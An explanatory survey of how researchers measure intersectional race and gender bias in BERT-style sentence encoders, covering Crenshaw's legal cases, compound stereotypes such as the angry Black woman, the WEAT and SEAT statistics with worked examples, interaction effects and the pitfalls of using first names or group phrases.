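# Intersectional race and gender bias in BERT-style sentence encoders

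## Compound stereotypes, sentence encoders and the basic association test

A sentence encoder is a program that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other software can use in place of the words. A search engine can rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector, and a classifier can learn which vectors belong to spam or hostile comments. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Encoders learn from very large collections of human writing, so their vectors can contain the associations in that writing, including stereotypes about race and gender.

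Intersectional race and gender bias concerns how models treat people based on the combination of their race and gender, especially Black women. A model shows an intersectional effect when its treatment of text about a Black woman, for example, differs from the sum of the separate effects of her race and gender. The idea comes from American discrimination law, and the usual way of measuring it in a model is adapted from a psychological test of reaction times. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT and other models of that period.

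### How separate counts of race and sex miss Black women

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw examined how American courts had handled discrimination suits by Black women. Her main case is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the carmaker over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman who had joined after 1970 lost her job. The court found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward, because the company had employed women, all of them White, for years before 1964. It dismissed the race complaint and recommended merging it with another suit against the same employer. It also refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women, allowing a race claim or a sex claim "but not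 a combination of both".

Counting women at General Motors as a single group was a mistake because the inclusion of White women hid the absence of Black women. Crenshaw calls this approach a single-axis framework. In practice, she argues, it treats White women as the standard case of sex discrimination and Black men as the standard case of race discrimination, and it protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of either group. She adds in a footnote that she knows of no court that rejected a White man's "reverse discrimination" suit on these grounds, though his claim also combines race and sex.

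In another of her cases, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the firm because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore could not use the company's overall figures on sex or race and had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Over the three years in dispute, White men held between 70.3 and 76.8 per cent of first-level supervisor posts and Black women between 0 and 2.2 per cent. But the figures for Black women covered so few people that the court found no proof of a discriminatory effect. Tests of language models have the same problem, because a narrower group has fewer words that can stand for it.

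Crenshaw argues that Black women's treatment is sometimes distinct, but not always. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury can come from a car on one road or from cars on several. By her account, Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as White women, sometimes the same as Black men, and often both together. Sometimes they face discrimination "as Black women", which she says is not the sum of the other two. Only this last kind is an intersectional effect in the strict sense, although the double burden of the other two can also be severe.

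### Stereotypes that belong to the combination

Psychologists turned the legal argument into claims about how people picture groups. Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach proposed intersectional invisibility in 2008. According to the summary in *Intersecting race and gender stereotypes* (Phills, Williams and colleagues, 2017), people tend to take a heterosexual White man as the typical person. They therefore picture a typical Black person as a man and a typical woman as White, and are less likely to think of Black women, who fit neither picture well, as members of either group. In some experiments, participants asked to imagine a Black person tended to imagine a man. The pattern does not hold for every group, since people appear to associate East Asians more strongly with women.

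Phills and colleagues also tested whether, as the idea implies, prejudice against a racial group follows stereotypes of its men more than stereotypes of its women. Among 45 White students at an English university, stereotyping of Black men predicted prejudice against Black people with a slope of 0.37, and stereotyping of Black women predicted it with a slope of 0.34. The first slope was just significant and the second was not, but the two are nearly equal, so the support is weaker than their abstract suggests.

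Asking people directly what the stereotypes are gives better evidence. Ghavami and Peplau did this in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013). They asked American undergraduates to list attributes of an ethnic group, of men or women in general, or of a pairing such as Black men or Latina women, and then compared the lists. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes* reproduces the most common answers. Participants described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family-oriented housewives, but did not describe Middle Eastern people in general or Middle Eastern men in any of these ways. The literature on language models calls a trait an emergent stereotype when people attach it to a combined group but to neither of the broader groups it belongs to.

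The lists also tend to match what the invisibility idea predicts. Phills and colleagues report that twelve of the fifteen traits participants named most often for Black men were also on the top list for Black people, compared with five for Black women. Descriptions of "women" without a stated ethnicity were closest to those of White women. A researcher who tests a model for stereotypes of "Black people" and of "women" may therefore be testing mostly stereotypes of Black men and of White women.

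Among compound stereotypes, research on sentence encoders has most directly tested the angry Black woman, also known as Sapphire, which portrays Black women as loud, angry and overbearing. Researchers usually cite the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who discusses the stereotype in a few pages of her 2004 book *Black Sexual Politics*. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the adjectives for their test in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* from those pages. They point out that the stereotype contradicts common associations with women in general, which suggests that the supposedly neutral category of women is implicitly White.

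In the student lists, though, whether the stereotype counts as unique to Black women depends on which of its adjectives a researcher picks. W. W. Norton's table lists "loud" for Black people, Black men and Black women, so that adjective is not emergent. The table lists "have an attitude" for Black women and "quick to anger" for Black men, with a mark showing that participants gave "quick to anger" to men only.

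Anger is more prominent in a newer study, *Intersectional stereotypes* (Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 426 Americans. In April 2019, they had listed up to five words that most people associate with various groups of women, with between 82 and 89 people answering for each group. They listed "loud" 44 times, "rude" 25 times and "angry" 15 times for Black women, and "rude" 4 times for White women. Because the question was about what society believes, the answers show that people know the stereotype, not that they hold it.

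The same study's main comparison, which crossed race with age, gives a sense of how common emergent traits are. Out of 22 traits, only "religious" was named more often for old Black women than for either Black women or old women. Most of the others followed one of the two broader groups, and "loud" fell in between. Gans and colleagues call this partial support for the intersectional view. People do express emergent stereotypes when they are free to write what they like, but much of what they say about a combined group they also say about one of the broader groups.

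### From fixed word vectors to BERT

Before BERT, most language software used static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The standard sets are word2vec and GloVe, which both learn from which words occur near one another in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used a GloVe set that its makers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. It has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words and symbols.

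Static embeddings have two drawbacks for studying combined groups. They give all senses of a word the same vector, so a name such as Will shares its vector with other uses of the word. The GloVe set also has no vectors for phrases, such as "Black women", only for the separate words "Black" and "women", so researchers had to use first names to represent the group.

BERT is a contextual encoder, which means that the vector it gives a word depends on the surrounding text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed it to use the words on both sides of a word at every stage of processing. In outline, a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, using a scheme named WordPiece. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break up, so "embeddings" becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". The tokeniser also puts a marker named CLS, for "classification", at the start and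 a separator at the end. Each piece then gets a starting vector that depends only on the piece and its position.

BERT then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller standard version and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a step called self-attention computes how relevant every piece is to every other and mixes their information in those proportions. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a loan. The last layer outputs one token vector for each piece, plus one for the CLS marker.

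Training sets the layers' weights through a fill-in-the-blank exercise. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the procedure masks 15 per cent of the tokens and the model has to predict them from the rest. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. The model can also learn stereotypes this way. If the training text mostly writes "she" after "the nurse said that", a model that gives "she" a higher probability scores better, and the exercise doesn't distinguish facts from prejudices. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage follows another. According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), the text for both exercises came to 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

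Many uses need one vector for the whole sentence, but BERT produces one for every token. Reducing these to a single vector is called pooling. One can average the token vectors, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep only one token's vector. May and colleagues used the average for ELMo, another early contextual encoder, the last token's vector for GPT, and the CLS token's vector for BERT. In the large version of BERT, this vector has 1,024 numbers.

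Sources disagree about how well the CLS vector summarises a sequence. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* describes it as holding most of the sequence's information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that it discards useful information that other tokens and earlier layers keep. The second view is safer for bias tests because they mostly use BERT without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the only task that trains the CLS vector directly is predicting whether two passages are consecutive, which doesn't require the vector to summarise what a sentence says about a person.

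### The Word Embedding Association Test

To say that two vectors are close one needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

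Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan presented a bias test called the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017. It is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced for human subjects in 1998. In the human test, people sort words as fast as they can, with two categories sharing one response. Most people are faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as a difference in association. WEAT measures association by cosine similarity instead of speed.

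The test needs four sets of words. X and Y are target sets of equal size, for example names typical of two groups. A and B are attribute sets, for example pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets an association score, its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

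A and B stay fixed throughout a test, so the score can be shortened to *s*(*w*). The test statistic is the difference between the two target sets' totals:

$$S(X,Y) = \sum_{x\in X}s(x) - \sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

For a p-value, one pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and finds how often a split gives a larger statistic than the real one:

$$p = \Pr\left[S(X_i,Y_i) > S(X,Y)\right]$$

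The effect size *d* is the difference between the two sets' mean scores, written with a bar, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of all the scores together:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\mathrm{SD}_{X\cup Y}}$$

With GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (*d* = 1.50, against 1.35 in the human test), that European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41 against 1.17), and that men's names were closer to career words and women's to family words (1.81 against 0.72). The two sets of effect sizes are not comparable, because the subjects in the human test are people, while those in WEAT, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress, are words. The larger *d* for gender and careers is therefore not evidence that web text is more sexist than the people who took the test.

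These first tests were also single-axis in Crenshaw's sense. The race test pooled men's and women's names. The career test used sixteen names, including John, Paul, Greg, Amy, Lisa and Donna. Paul, Greg and Donna are also on the draft's list of European American names, and none of the sixteen is on its African American lists, so the test very likely measured a stereotype about White men and White women.

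The formulas work on any vectors, so May and colleagues applied them to vectors for whole sentences in their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

### A worked example

Suppose X holds two names typical of White women and Y two names typical of Black women, with pleasant words in A and unpleasant words in B. Say the White women's names score 0.10 and 0.06 and the Black women's names 0.02 and −0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0.00, a gap of 0.08, so the White women's names lie nearer the pleasant words. Race alone could explain this, since names of White and Black men might show the same gap.

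The four scores have a mean of 0.04 and differ from it by 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The squares of these differences add up to 0.008. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0447, and a *d* of 1.79. Dividing by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0516, and a *d* of 1.55. The formula above does not specify which to use. The choice hardly matters with long word lists, but with two names per side it changes *d* by more than 10%.

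There are six ways to split four names into two pairs, with test statistics of 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real split scores 0.16 and no other split exceeds it, so the formula as printed gives a p-value of zero, which is absurd for four names. Statisticians normally count the observed split as well, which gives one in six, or 0.17. With two names a side, the p-value can never be lower than that, however biased the model is. With three a side, there are 20 splits and the minimum is 0.05. A test needs at least five names a side, which give 252 splits, to get below the 0.01 threshold that May and colleagues use.

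The effect size *d* cannot exceed 2 when the sets are the same size and the standard deviation uses the population formula. It reaches 2 when all the scores within each set are identical, because every score is then half the gap between the set means away from the overall mean, which makes the standard deviation half the gap. Any variation within the sets raises the standard deviation and lowers *d*. With the sample formula and four names, the maximum is 1.73. Psychologists' rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large is for a different measure, Cohen's *d*, which normally divides by the variation within the groups and has no maximum. Cohen's *d* for the four names would be 2.83.

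The size of the differences in similarity does not affect *d* either. Dividing all four scores by 100 would leave *d* at 1.79, even though the names would then differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. The test may also overestimate bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test does so systematically.

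## Deciding what would count as an intersectional effect

A WEAT compares two groups at a time. Race and gender together make at least four groups, so anyone testing a model for bias against Black women has to decide whom to compare them with, and that choice limits what the result can show. Papers on sentence encoders use "intersectional bias" for three different findings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

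### Three claims under one name

The simplest claim is that a model treats Black women worse than a reference group, usually White men. This is a combined contrast, because the two groups differ in both race and gender. If White men's names lie closer to pleasant words than Black women's names do, Black women are at a disadvantage, but the reason could be race, gender or both.

A stronger claim is that Black women fare worse than we would expect from the separate effects of race and gender. This is an intersectional effect in the strict sense, which statisticians call an interaction.

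The remaining claim is about content, namely that the model gives Black women emergent stereotypes, which are traits it attaches neither to Black people nor to women in general. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) drew on Ghavami and Peplau's student lists and counted "confident", "overweight" and "promiscuous" among such traits. Since one of these is a compliment, a model could learn all three and still place Black women's names about as close to pleasant words as anyone else's. Without learning any new trait, a model could also place the names unusually far from pleasant words by applying stereotypes of Black people more strongly to women. An emergent trait need not be unique to one group. "Darkskinned" is on the lists for both Black women and Black men, probably because students describing Black people in general did not think it worth mentioning.

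### The interaction between race and gender

To calculate an interaction, one needs a mean association score for each of the four groups, for instance the average pleasantness of its names. White men serve as the starting point. Subtracting the race gap among men and the gender gap among White people from their score gives the score that Black women would have if the two effects simply added up. The interaction is the real score minus this prediction, which simplifies to

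$$I = \bar{s}_{\text{Black women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{Black men}} - \bar{s}_{\text{White women}} + \bar{s}_{\text{White men}}$$

A value of zero means the two effects add up exactly. With pleasantness scores, a negative value means Black women score lower than predicted, and a positive value means they score higher.

Suppose White men score 0.10, White women 0.08, Black men 0.04 and Black women 0.02. The race gap among men is 0.06 and the gender gap among White people is 0.02. Subtracting both gaps from White men's score gives a prediction of 0.02 for Black women, which matches their actual score. The combined contrast between White men and Black women is 0.08, larger than either gap. A paper could truthfully report that the model is more biased against Black women than against Black men or White women, even though the interaction is zero. If Black women scored −0.03 instead, the interaction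 would be −0.05.

| Case | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Combined contrast | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gaps add up | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Black women much lower | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Black women slightly higher | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | +0.01 |
| White women higher | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

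Black women faring worse than both Black men and White women does not establish an intersectional effect. If race and gender each disadvantage a group and the effects add up, the combined gap has to be the largest. It can be the largest even when Black women do better than adding the effects predicts, as they do with a score of 0.03.

In the last row of the table, Black women score the same 0.02 as in the first row, and the interaction comes entirely from a higher score for White women. The interaction alone doesn't identify which group differs from the others, so readers also need the four group means.

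The formula also equals the race gap among men minus the race gap among women, so showing an intersectional effect means showing that the race gap differs between the sexes. A statistically significant gap among women and an insignificant one among men are not enough, because the difference between the two gaps could still be noise. When the groups are equally variable and the same size, the standard error of an interaction is about 1.4 times that of a two-group contrast, so a researcher needs twice as many names per group for the same precision.

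Pooled comparisons can hide an interaction. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* (2022) criticises regressions that merely add a race effect to a gender effect, and cites a study by Schulman and colleagues in which doctors evaluated mock patients for referral to a heart procedure. In an invented example, if doctors referred 90 per cent of White men, White women and Black men but 80 per cent of Black women, the average would be 85 per cent for women and 85 per cent for Black patients. An additive regression would estimate a five-point penalty for being a woman and another five for being Black, even though White women and Black men were referred as often as White men. WEATs that pool men's and women's names to measure race have the same weakness.

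Percentages can also be compared on either an additive or a multiplicative scale. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of comments by White men, 4 per cent by White women and 6 per cent by Black men. Adding the gaps predicts 8 per cent for Black women, while multiplying the ratios predicts 12 per cent. A real rate of 10 per cent would be worse than expected on the additive scale and better than expected on the multiplicative scale. Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, reviewed 707 articles, mostly from psychology, sociology and health research, and consider the additive scale more relevant to public health. Of the 196 articles that used regressions with interactions, 57 per cent reported them only on the multiplicative scale. Subtraction is the sensible choice for association scores, which can be zero or negative, making their ratios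 meaningless.

### Why effect sizes from separate tests do not add up

The formula requires raw means, but papers on encoders usually report the effect size *d*. Each *d* is a gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores in that test, so *d* values from tests with different groups are in different units and can't be subtracted directly.

The first case in the table shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each group has two names, one 0.02 above the group's mean and one 0.02 below. With the population standard deviation, *d* is 1.66 for race among men, 0.89 for gender among White people and 1.79 for the combined contrast. The first two add up to 2.55. Because 1.79 is well below that, a reader might conclude that Black women fare much better than predicted, even though the interaction is exactly zero. No combined contrast could reach 2.55, since *d* cannot exceed 2.

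A difference in spread can also create an apparent interaction. If one of the two names for Black women were 0.06 above their mean and the other 0.06 below it, the race gap among women would still be 0.06, the same as among men, but its *d* would fall to 1.11. The model would then appear to have a weaker racial bias against women than against men.

Published results have this problem too. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, tested single names for pleasantness in the smaller version of BERT. Their *d* for race was 0.37 among men and 1.13 among women, a difference of −0.76. Their *d* for gender was −0.42 among White names and 0.96 among Black names, a difference of −1.38. If both subtractions used raw means from the same lists of names, they would give the same interaction. The sign is still usable here because *d* always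 has the same sign as the gap between means. White men's names scored below White women's, and Black men's names scored above Black women's, so the interaction was negative whatever the denominators, though the gap among White names was not statistically significant. The size of the interaction cannot be recovered from the effect sizes alone. Publishing the four means would solve the problem, and a researcher who wants a standardised figure can divide the interaction by a single standard deviation for all four groups.

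### What the existing designs compare

May and colleagues' angry Black woman test compares Black women's names with White women's names, so it measures a difference by race among women. It can show that a model links Black women more closely than White women to the stereotype's adjectives. But because it includes no men, it cannot distinguish a stereotype of Black women from one of Black people. This is a realistic worry, since Ghavami and Peplau's students described Black men as quick to anger. May and colleagues write that an additive model of racism and sexism does not anticipate the stereotype well. That may be true of the stereotype in American culture, but their test cannot show that it is true of an encoder.

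Guo and Caliskan's main tests vary race and gender together, comparing Black women's names with White men's. The attribute words are traits that students gave for Black women and traits for White men, such as "rich" and "tall". They conclude that intersectional biases are the largest they found. However, the tests they compare differ in both names and attribute words, so the ranking doesn't show whether the effects of race and gender are additive. One of their lists for Black women also contains "athletic" and "ghetto", which students gave for Black people in general.

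Their appendix compares every pair of groups on the same pleasant and unpleasant words, and for BERT the results differ. White men's names were closer to pleasant words than Black men's names were, with a *d* of 0.40 pooled over many sentences, but only slightly closer than Black women's, with a *d* of 0.10. When all the models read the same sentences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.32. In both versions, Black women's names were closer to pleasant words than Black men's were. A group disadvantaged by both race and gender in society need not rank last on every measure.

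Lepori (2020), *Unequal Representations*, compares three groups to test whether BERT represents Black women as less female than White women and less Black than Black men, as intersectional invisibility would predict. The distances between BERT's vectors fitted a simple pattern that groups words for women with White women better than one that groups them with Black women, with correlations of 0.110 and 0.050. Lepori points out that a model can encode differences like this without encoding any stereotype. The study also does not check whether BERT represents Black men as less male than White men. If BERT does, the word "Black" may weaken the link to gender for both men and women, and the result would not be particular to Black women.

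Tan and Celis cover all four groups needed to calculate the interaction, but they compare the groups in pairs and do not calculate it. They conclude that bias against Black women exceeds bias against Black people or women in general by comparing the effect sizes for those pairs. The effect sizes could follow this pattern even if the interaction were zero. Tan and Celis acknowledge that more work is needed on how the identities interact, and researchers have since calculated the interaction in fill-in-the-blank tests.

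### Whether a number can capture intersectionality

For many scholars of intersectionality, even a well-measured interaction does not capture what the term means. Writing about public health in 2012, Lisa Bowleg described intersectionality as a framework in which categories such as race and gender meet in a person's experience and reflect social systems of privilege and oppression, such as racism and sexism. A test on names includes the categories but leaves out the experience and the systems. According to *Mental health and substance use among women and men* (2019), Bowleg holds that intersectionality should serve as a framework for analysis rather than as a theory with testable variables.

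Bauer and colleagues summarise a related complaint from the political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock. Researchers sometimes treat a test for an interaction as a test of intersectionality itself, which Hancock calls "intersectionality-as-testable-explanation". They may also assume that people with several marginalised identities always fare worst. Tan and Celis come close to this when they justify their tests by saying that the lived experience of such groups is "cumulatively worse" than that of groups with one minority identity. On that assumption, Guo and Caliskan's pleasantness scores would count against intersectionality, although they measure only how one model places some names relative to some words.

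Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, extend the criticism to research on AI. They checked 30 papers on AI fairness against six themes from the sociological literature, and counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed even one of three or four guiding questions. By this lenient standard, 97 per cent of the papers engaged with complexity but only 53 per cent with power. Engaging with complexity often meant dividing people into more groups. The sample is small, and some papers may have had only one annotator. Still, the pattern fits research on encoders, where researchers write much more about word lists than about who chose the training text or who decides to use the vectors to sort job applications. Ovalle and colleagues particularly object to writing as if a system exerts power by itself, because this leaves out the people who made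 it.

Researchers who favour quantitative work accept much of this. Bauer and colleagues write that intersectionality "structures the question, rather than hypothesizing the answer". It gives researchers a reason to let results differ between groups, which an additive regression cannot do, but it does not predict which group will do worst or that an interaction will appear. *Understanding unequal ageing* (2020) argues that finding no interaction does not disprove intersectionality, and reports that differences in health between combined groups are typically large and mostly additive. Similarly, Black women score lowest of the four groups in the first case in the table, and a system that ranked people by those scores would put them last with or without an interaction.

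The two sides disagree less about measurement than about what to conclude from it. Ovalle and colleagues state that they do not reject comparisons between subgroups. Bauer and colleagues report a worry that documenting inequalities in ever finer detail can make them look like inherent differences between groups. They also doubt that quantitative research, which depends on sorting people into categories, can accommodate the strand of intersectional theory that criticises those categories. Tests of encoders depend on this sorting too, because someone has to decide which names count as Black.

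The objection is persuasive against papers that present a score as confirming the theory, as Lepori does in describing the results as "predicted by the theory of intersectionality". It is weaker against a limited claim, such as that a particular encoder places Black women's names further from pleasant words than race and gender separately predict. Crenshaw's main case needed both figures that counted Black women separately and an account of how the seniority system turned their past exclusion into lost jobs.

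## Choosing names or group terms and checking how BERT reads them

To compare Black women with other groups, researchers usually represent each group with first names, such as "Lakisha", or phrases, such as "Black woman". May and colleagues tried both and got significant results more often with names. A test that uses names depends on whether BERT associates them with the intended race and gender. Phrases state both outright, which creates different problems.

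### What a first name signals

Two lists of names recur in this research. The first comes from Greenwald et al.'s 1998 Implicit Association Test, and Caliskan et al., May et al., and Tan and Celis all drew on it. The second comes from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of discrimination in online advertising. Sweeney took most of the names from studies of birth records in Massachusetts and California. Her list includes Keisha, Latonya and Shanice for Black women and Emily, Jill and Claire for White women.

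In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) tested whether people associate such names with the race researchers intend. He asked 7,881 Americans which race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names, 80 of them Black and 80 White according to New York birth records. Respondents identified Black names as Black 75 per cent of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the education of the mothers who chose them. It was 91.8 per cent for names from the least educated quarter, such as DaShawn and Tanisha, and 59.5 per cent for names from the most educated quarter, such as Jalen and Nia.

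The most recognisable Black names also suggest a lower social class. In five surveys with 11,530 respondents, reported in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) found that people assumed someone with a Black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a White name. The gap in perceived class remained when the survey stated the person's education, though it was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. If BERT places Lakisha far from pleasant words, the reason could be what people write about race, what they write about poverty, or both.

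Careful selection can reduce this problem. Among the New York births, DaQuan and Jabari were similar by race, with about 92 per cent of the boys given each name having Black mothers. But only 12.8 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari.

Gaddis also found that people recognised Black women's names as Black 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for Black men's names. Recognition of White names barely differed by gender. If a model had the same weakness, the measured race gap would be smaller among women than among men just because Black women's names signal race less clearly. A researcher could mistake that for an intersectional effect.

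Most Black people do not have a distinctively Black name. In the New York records, 18.9 per cent of Black children had one, and many others had names such as Ashley and Joshua that White mothers also chose. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, urge researchers to be clear about whether they are studying names or people. A test that uses the names Lakisha and Tanisha covers text about women with names like these, and its result may not hold for a Black woman named Ashley.

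### Rare names and word pieces

BERT's tokeniser splits many rare names into pieces. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied the effect on 3,757 American first names. They labelled each name with the race most of its bearers reported in mortgage records and the sex of most babies given it in 1990. They also counted how often each name occurs in a reconstruction of BERT's training text.

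| Group | Names on the list | Median count in Wikipedia | Share BERT keeps whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 32 | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| White women | 1,621 | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Black women | 37 | 1,566 | 8.1% |

For Black women, 8.1 per cent is three names. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that the list has few Black names partly because White Americans have had easier access to mortgages.

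The racial gap in how often BERT splits names is only 5.6 percentage points for men's names but 22.7 points for women's, an interaction of −17.1 points. So if splitting a name lowered its association score for purely technical reasons, a test would show an intersectional effect against Black women even in a model with no stereotypes about them.

Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 Reddit sentences and found that the rarer a name was, the less its vector changed between sentences. In the BERT layer they judged best at capturing word meaning, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and its vector's similarity across sentences was −0.69. BERT apparently uses less of the surrounding text when it processes a rare name. Wolfe and Caliskan also argued that BERT had overfitted rare names by learning too closely the few contexts it had seen them in. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum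 to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code behind that argument, and the supporting correlations were no longer significant once the bug was fixed. The finding about similarity across sentences does not depend on the faulty code.

Their best-known result is that rarer non-White names lie further from pleasant words in BERT. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with the longer of two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, but −0.02 with the shorter one. Only 69 of the 920 non-White names are Black names, so the result is weak evidence on whether rarity makes Black names in particular seem less pleasant.

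An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of how a name is split into word pieces from the effects of race and gender. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and swapped 686 names into the questions. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". They then tested whether these rates could predict which of two groups a name belonged to, where chance accuracy is 50%.

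The records distinguished Black women's names from White women's names perfectly even when BERT kept all the names whole. They also distinguished Black women's names that BERT kept whole from those it split into three. Race and the number of pieces therefore each matter when the other, along with gender, is held constant. However, An and Rudinger did not match the names on frequency, and two whole names can differ widely in how often they appear in BERT's training data. Their method also detects any difference in treatment, whether or not it harms anyone.

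Splitting names into pieces may matter less in newer models. According to *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the number of pieces does not seem to affect which of two names a large language model favours. The models favoured names that were more popular and more typical of White people, but the order of the two names had a bigger effect than either trait.

### Phrases that state race and gender

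Phrases such as "Black woman" avoid the problem of rare words because both words are common. But English-language writers often mention a woman's race if she is Black and leave it out if she is White. "White woman" is therefore fairly unusual and tends to occur where race is the subject, while most text about White women uses "woman". Comparing "Black woman" with "White woman" leaves out most of BERT's training text about White women, but using "woman" for the comparison instead mixes the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all.

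"Black" and "White" are also colours and surnames. Capital letters could help BERT tell these uses apart, but Lepori ran the phrase tests on the uncased version, which converts all text to lower case. This version must rely on the surrounding words to distinguish the racial term in "White woman" from the colour in "white paint".

Names and group labels can also lead to different conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) added either a user's name or a label such as "Black male" to the same requests for advice on health, pay and the law, then measured how the answers of three newer language models changed. Names from different lists changed the answers in almost identical ways, with a correlation of 0.99, while names and labels correlated at 0.84. The changes for Black and White users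 were nearly the same with names (0.99) but differed more with labels (0.89).

These models generate answers instead of producing vectors for other software, so the figures may not apply to BERT. But the result shows that two lists of names can agree closely and both be poor measures of race, which weakens the common defence of name tests that a second list gave the same answer.

### Lepori's test of whether BERT links the words to the right groups

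Before testing names for stereotypes, Lepori checked whether BERT associates women's names with women. The check, which included Black names, used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of distances between items.

1. Draw ten Black women's names, ten Black men's names and ten female words, such as "sister" and "she", and get BERT's vector for each. This gives 30 vectors and 435 pairs.
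2. Calculate the distance between the vectors in each pair as one minus their Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of their entries.
3. Write down two idealised patterns, called hypothesis models. In one, the female words belong with the women's names, so the distance is 0 within that combined cluster and among the men's names, and 1 between the two. In the other, the female words belong with the men's names.
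4. Correlate BERT's distances with each pattern. Real distances are never all 0 or 1, so neither pattern fits well, and what matters is which fits better.
5. Repeat this for 100 random samples and apply a sign test, which asks whether one pattern wins more often than chance would allow.

BERT failed this check for Black names. The pattern grouping female words with Black men's names had a correlation of 0.323, higher than the 0.116 for the pattern grouping them with Black women's names. BERT passed easily for White names, with correlations of 0.373 for women's names and 0.020 for men's. GloVe passed with the same Black names, so the names do carry gender information that a model can learn. Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names are too poor to use and switched to phrases.

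The phrase tests compare the vectors of single words inside template sentences. For the first test, Lepori took the vector of "Black" from sentences such as "The Black woman is here" and the vector of "White" from matching sentences about White women. As mentioned earlier, female words fitted White women better than Black women. For the second, Lepori replaced the names with the words for women and men in sentences about Black people, and used "Black" in "Black person" or "Black people" as the concept. The concept fitted the words for men (0.289) better than those for women (0.253).

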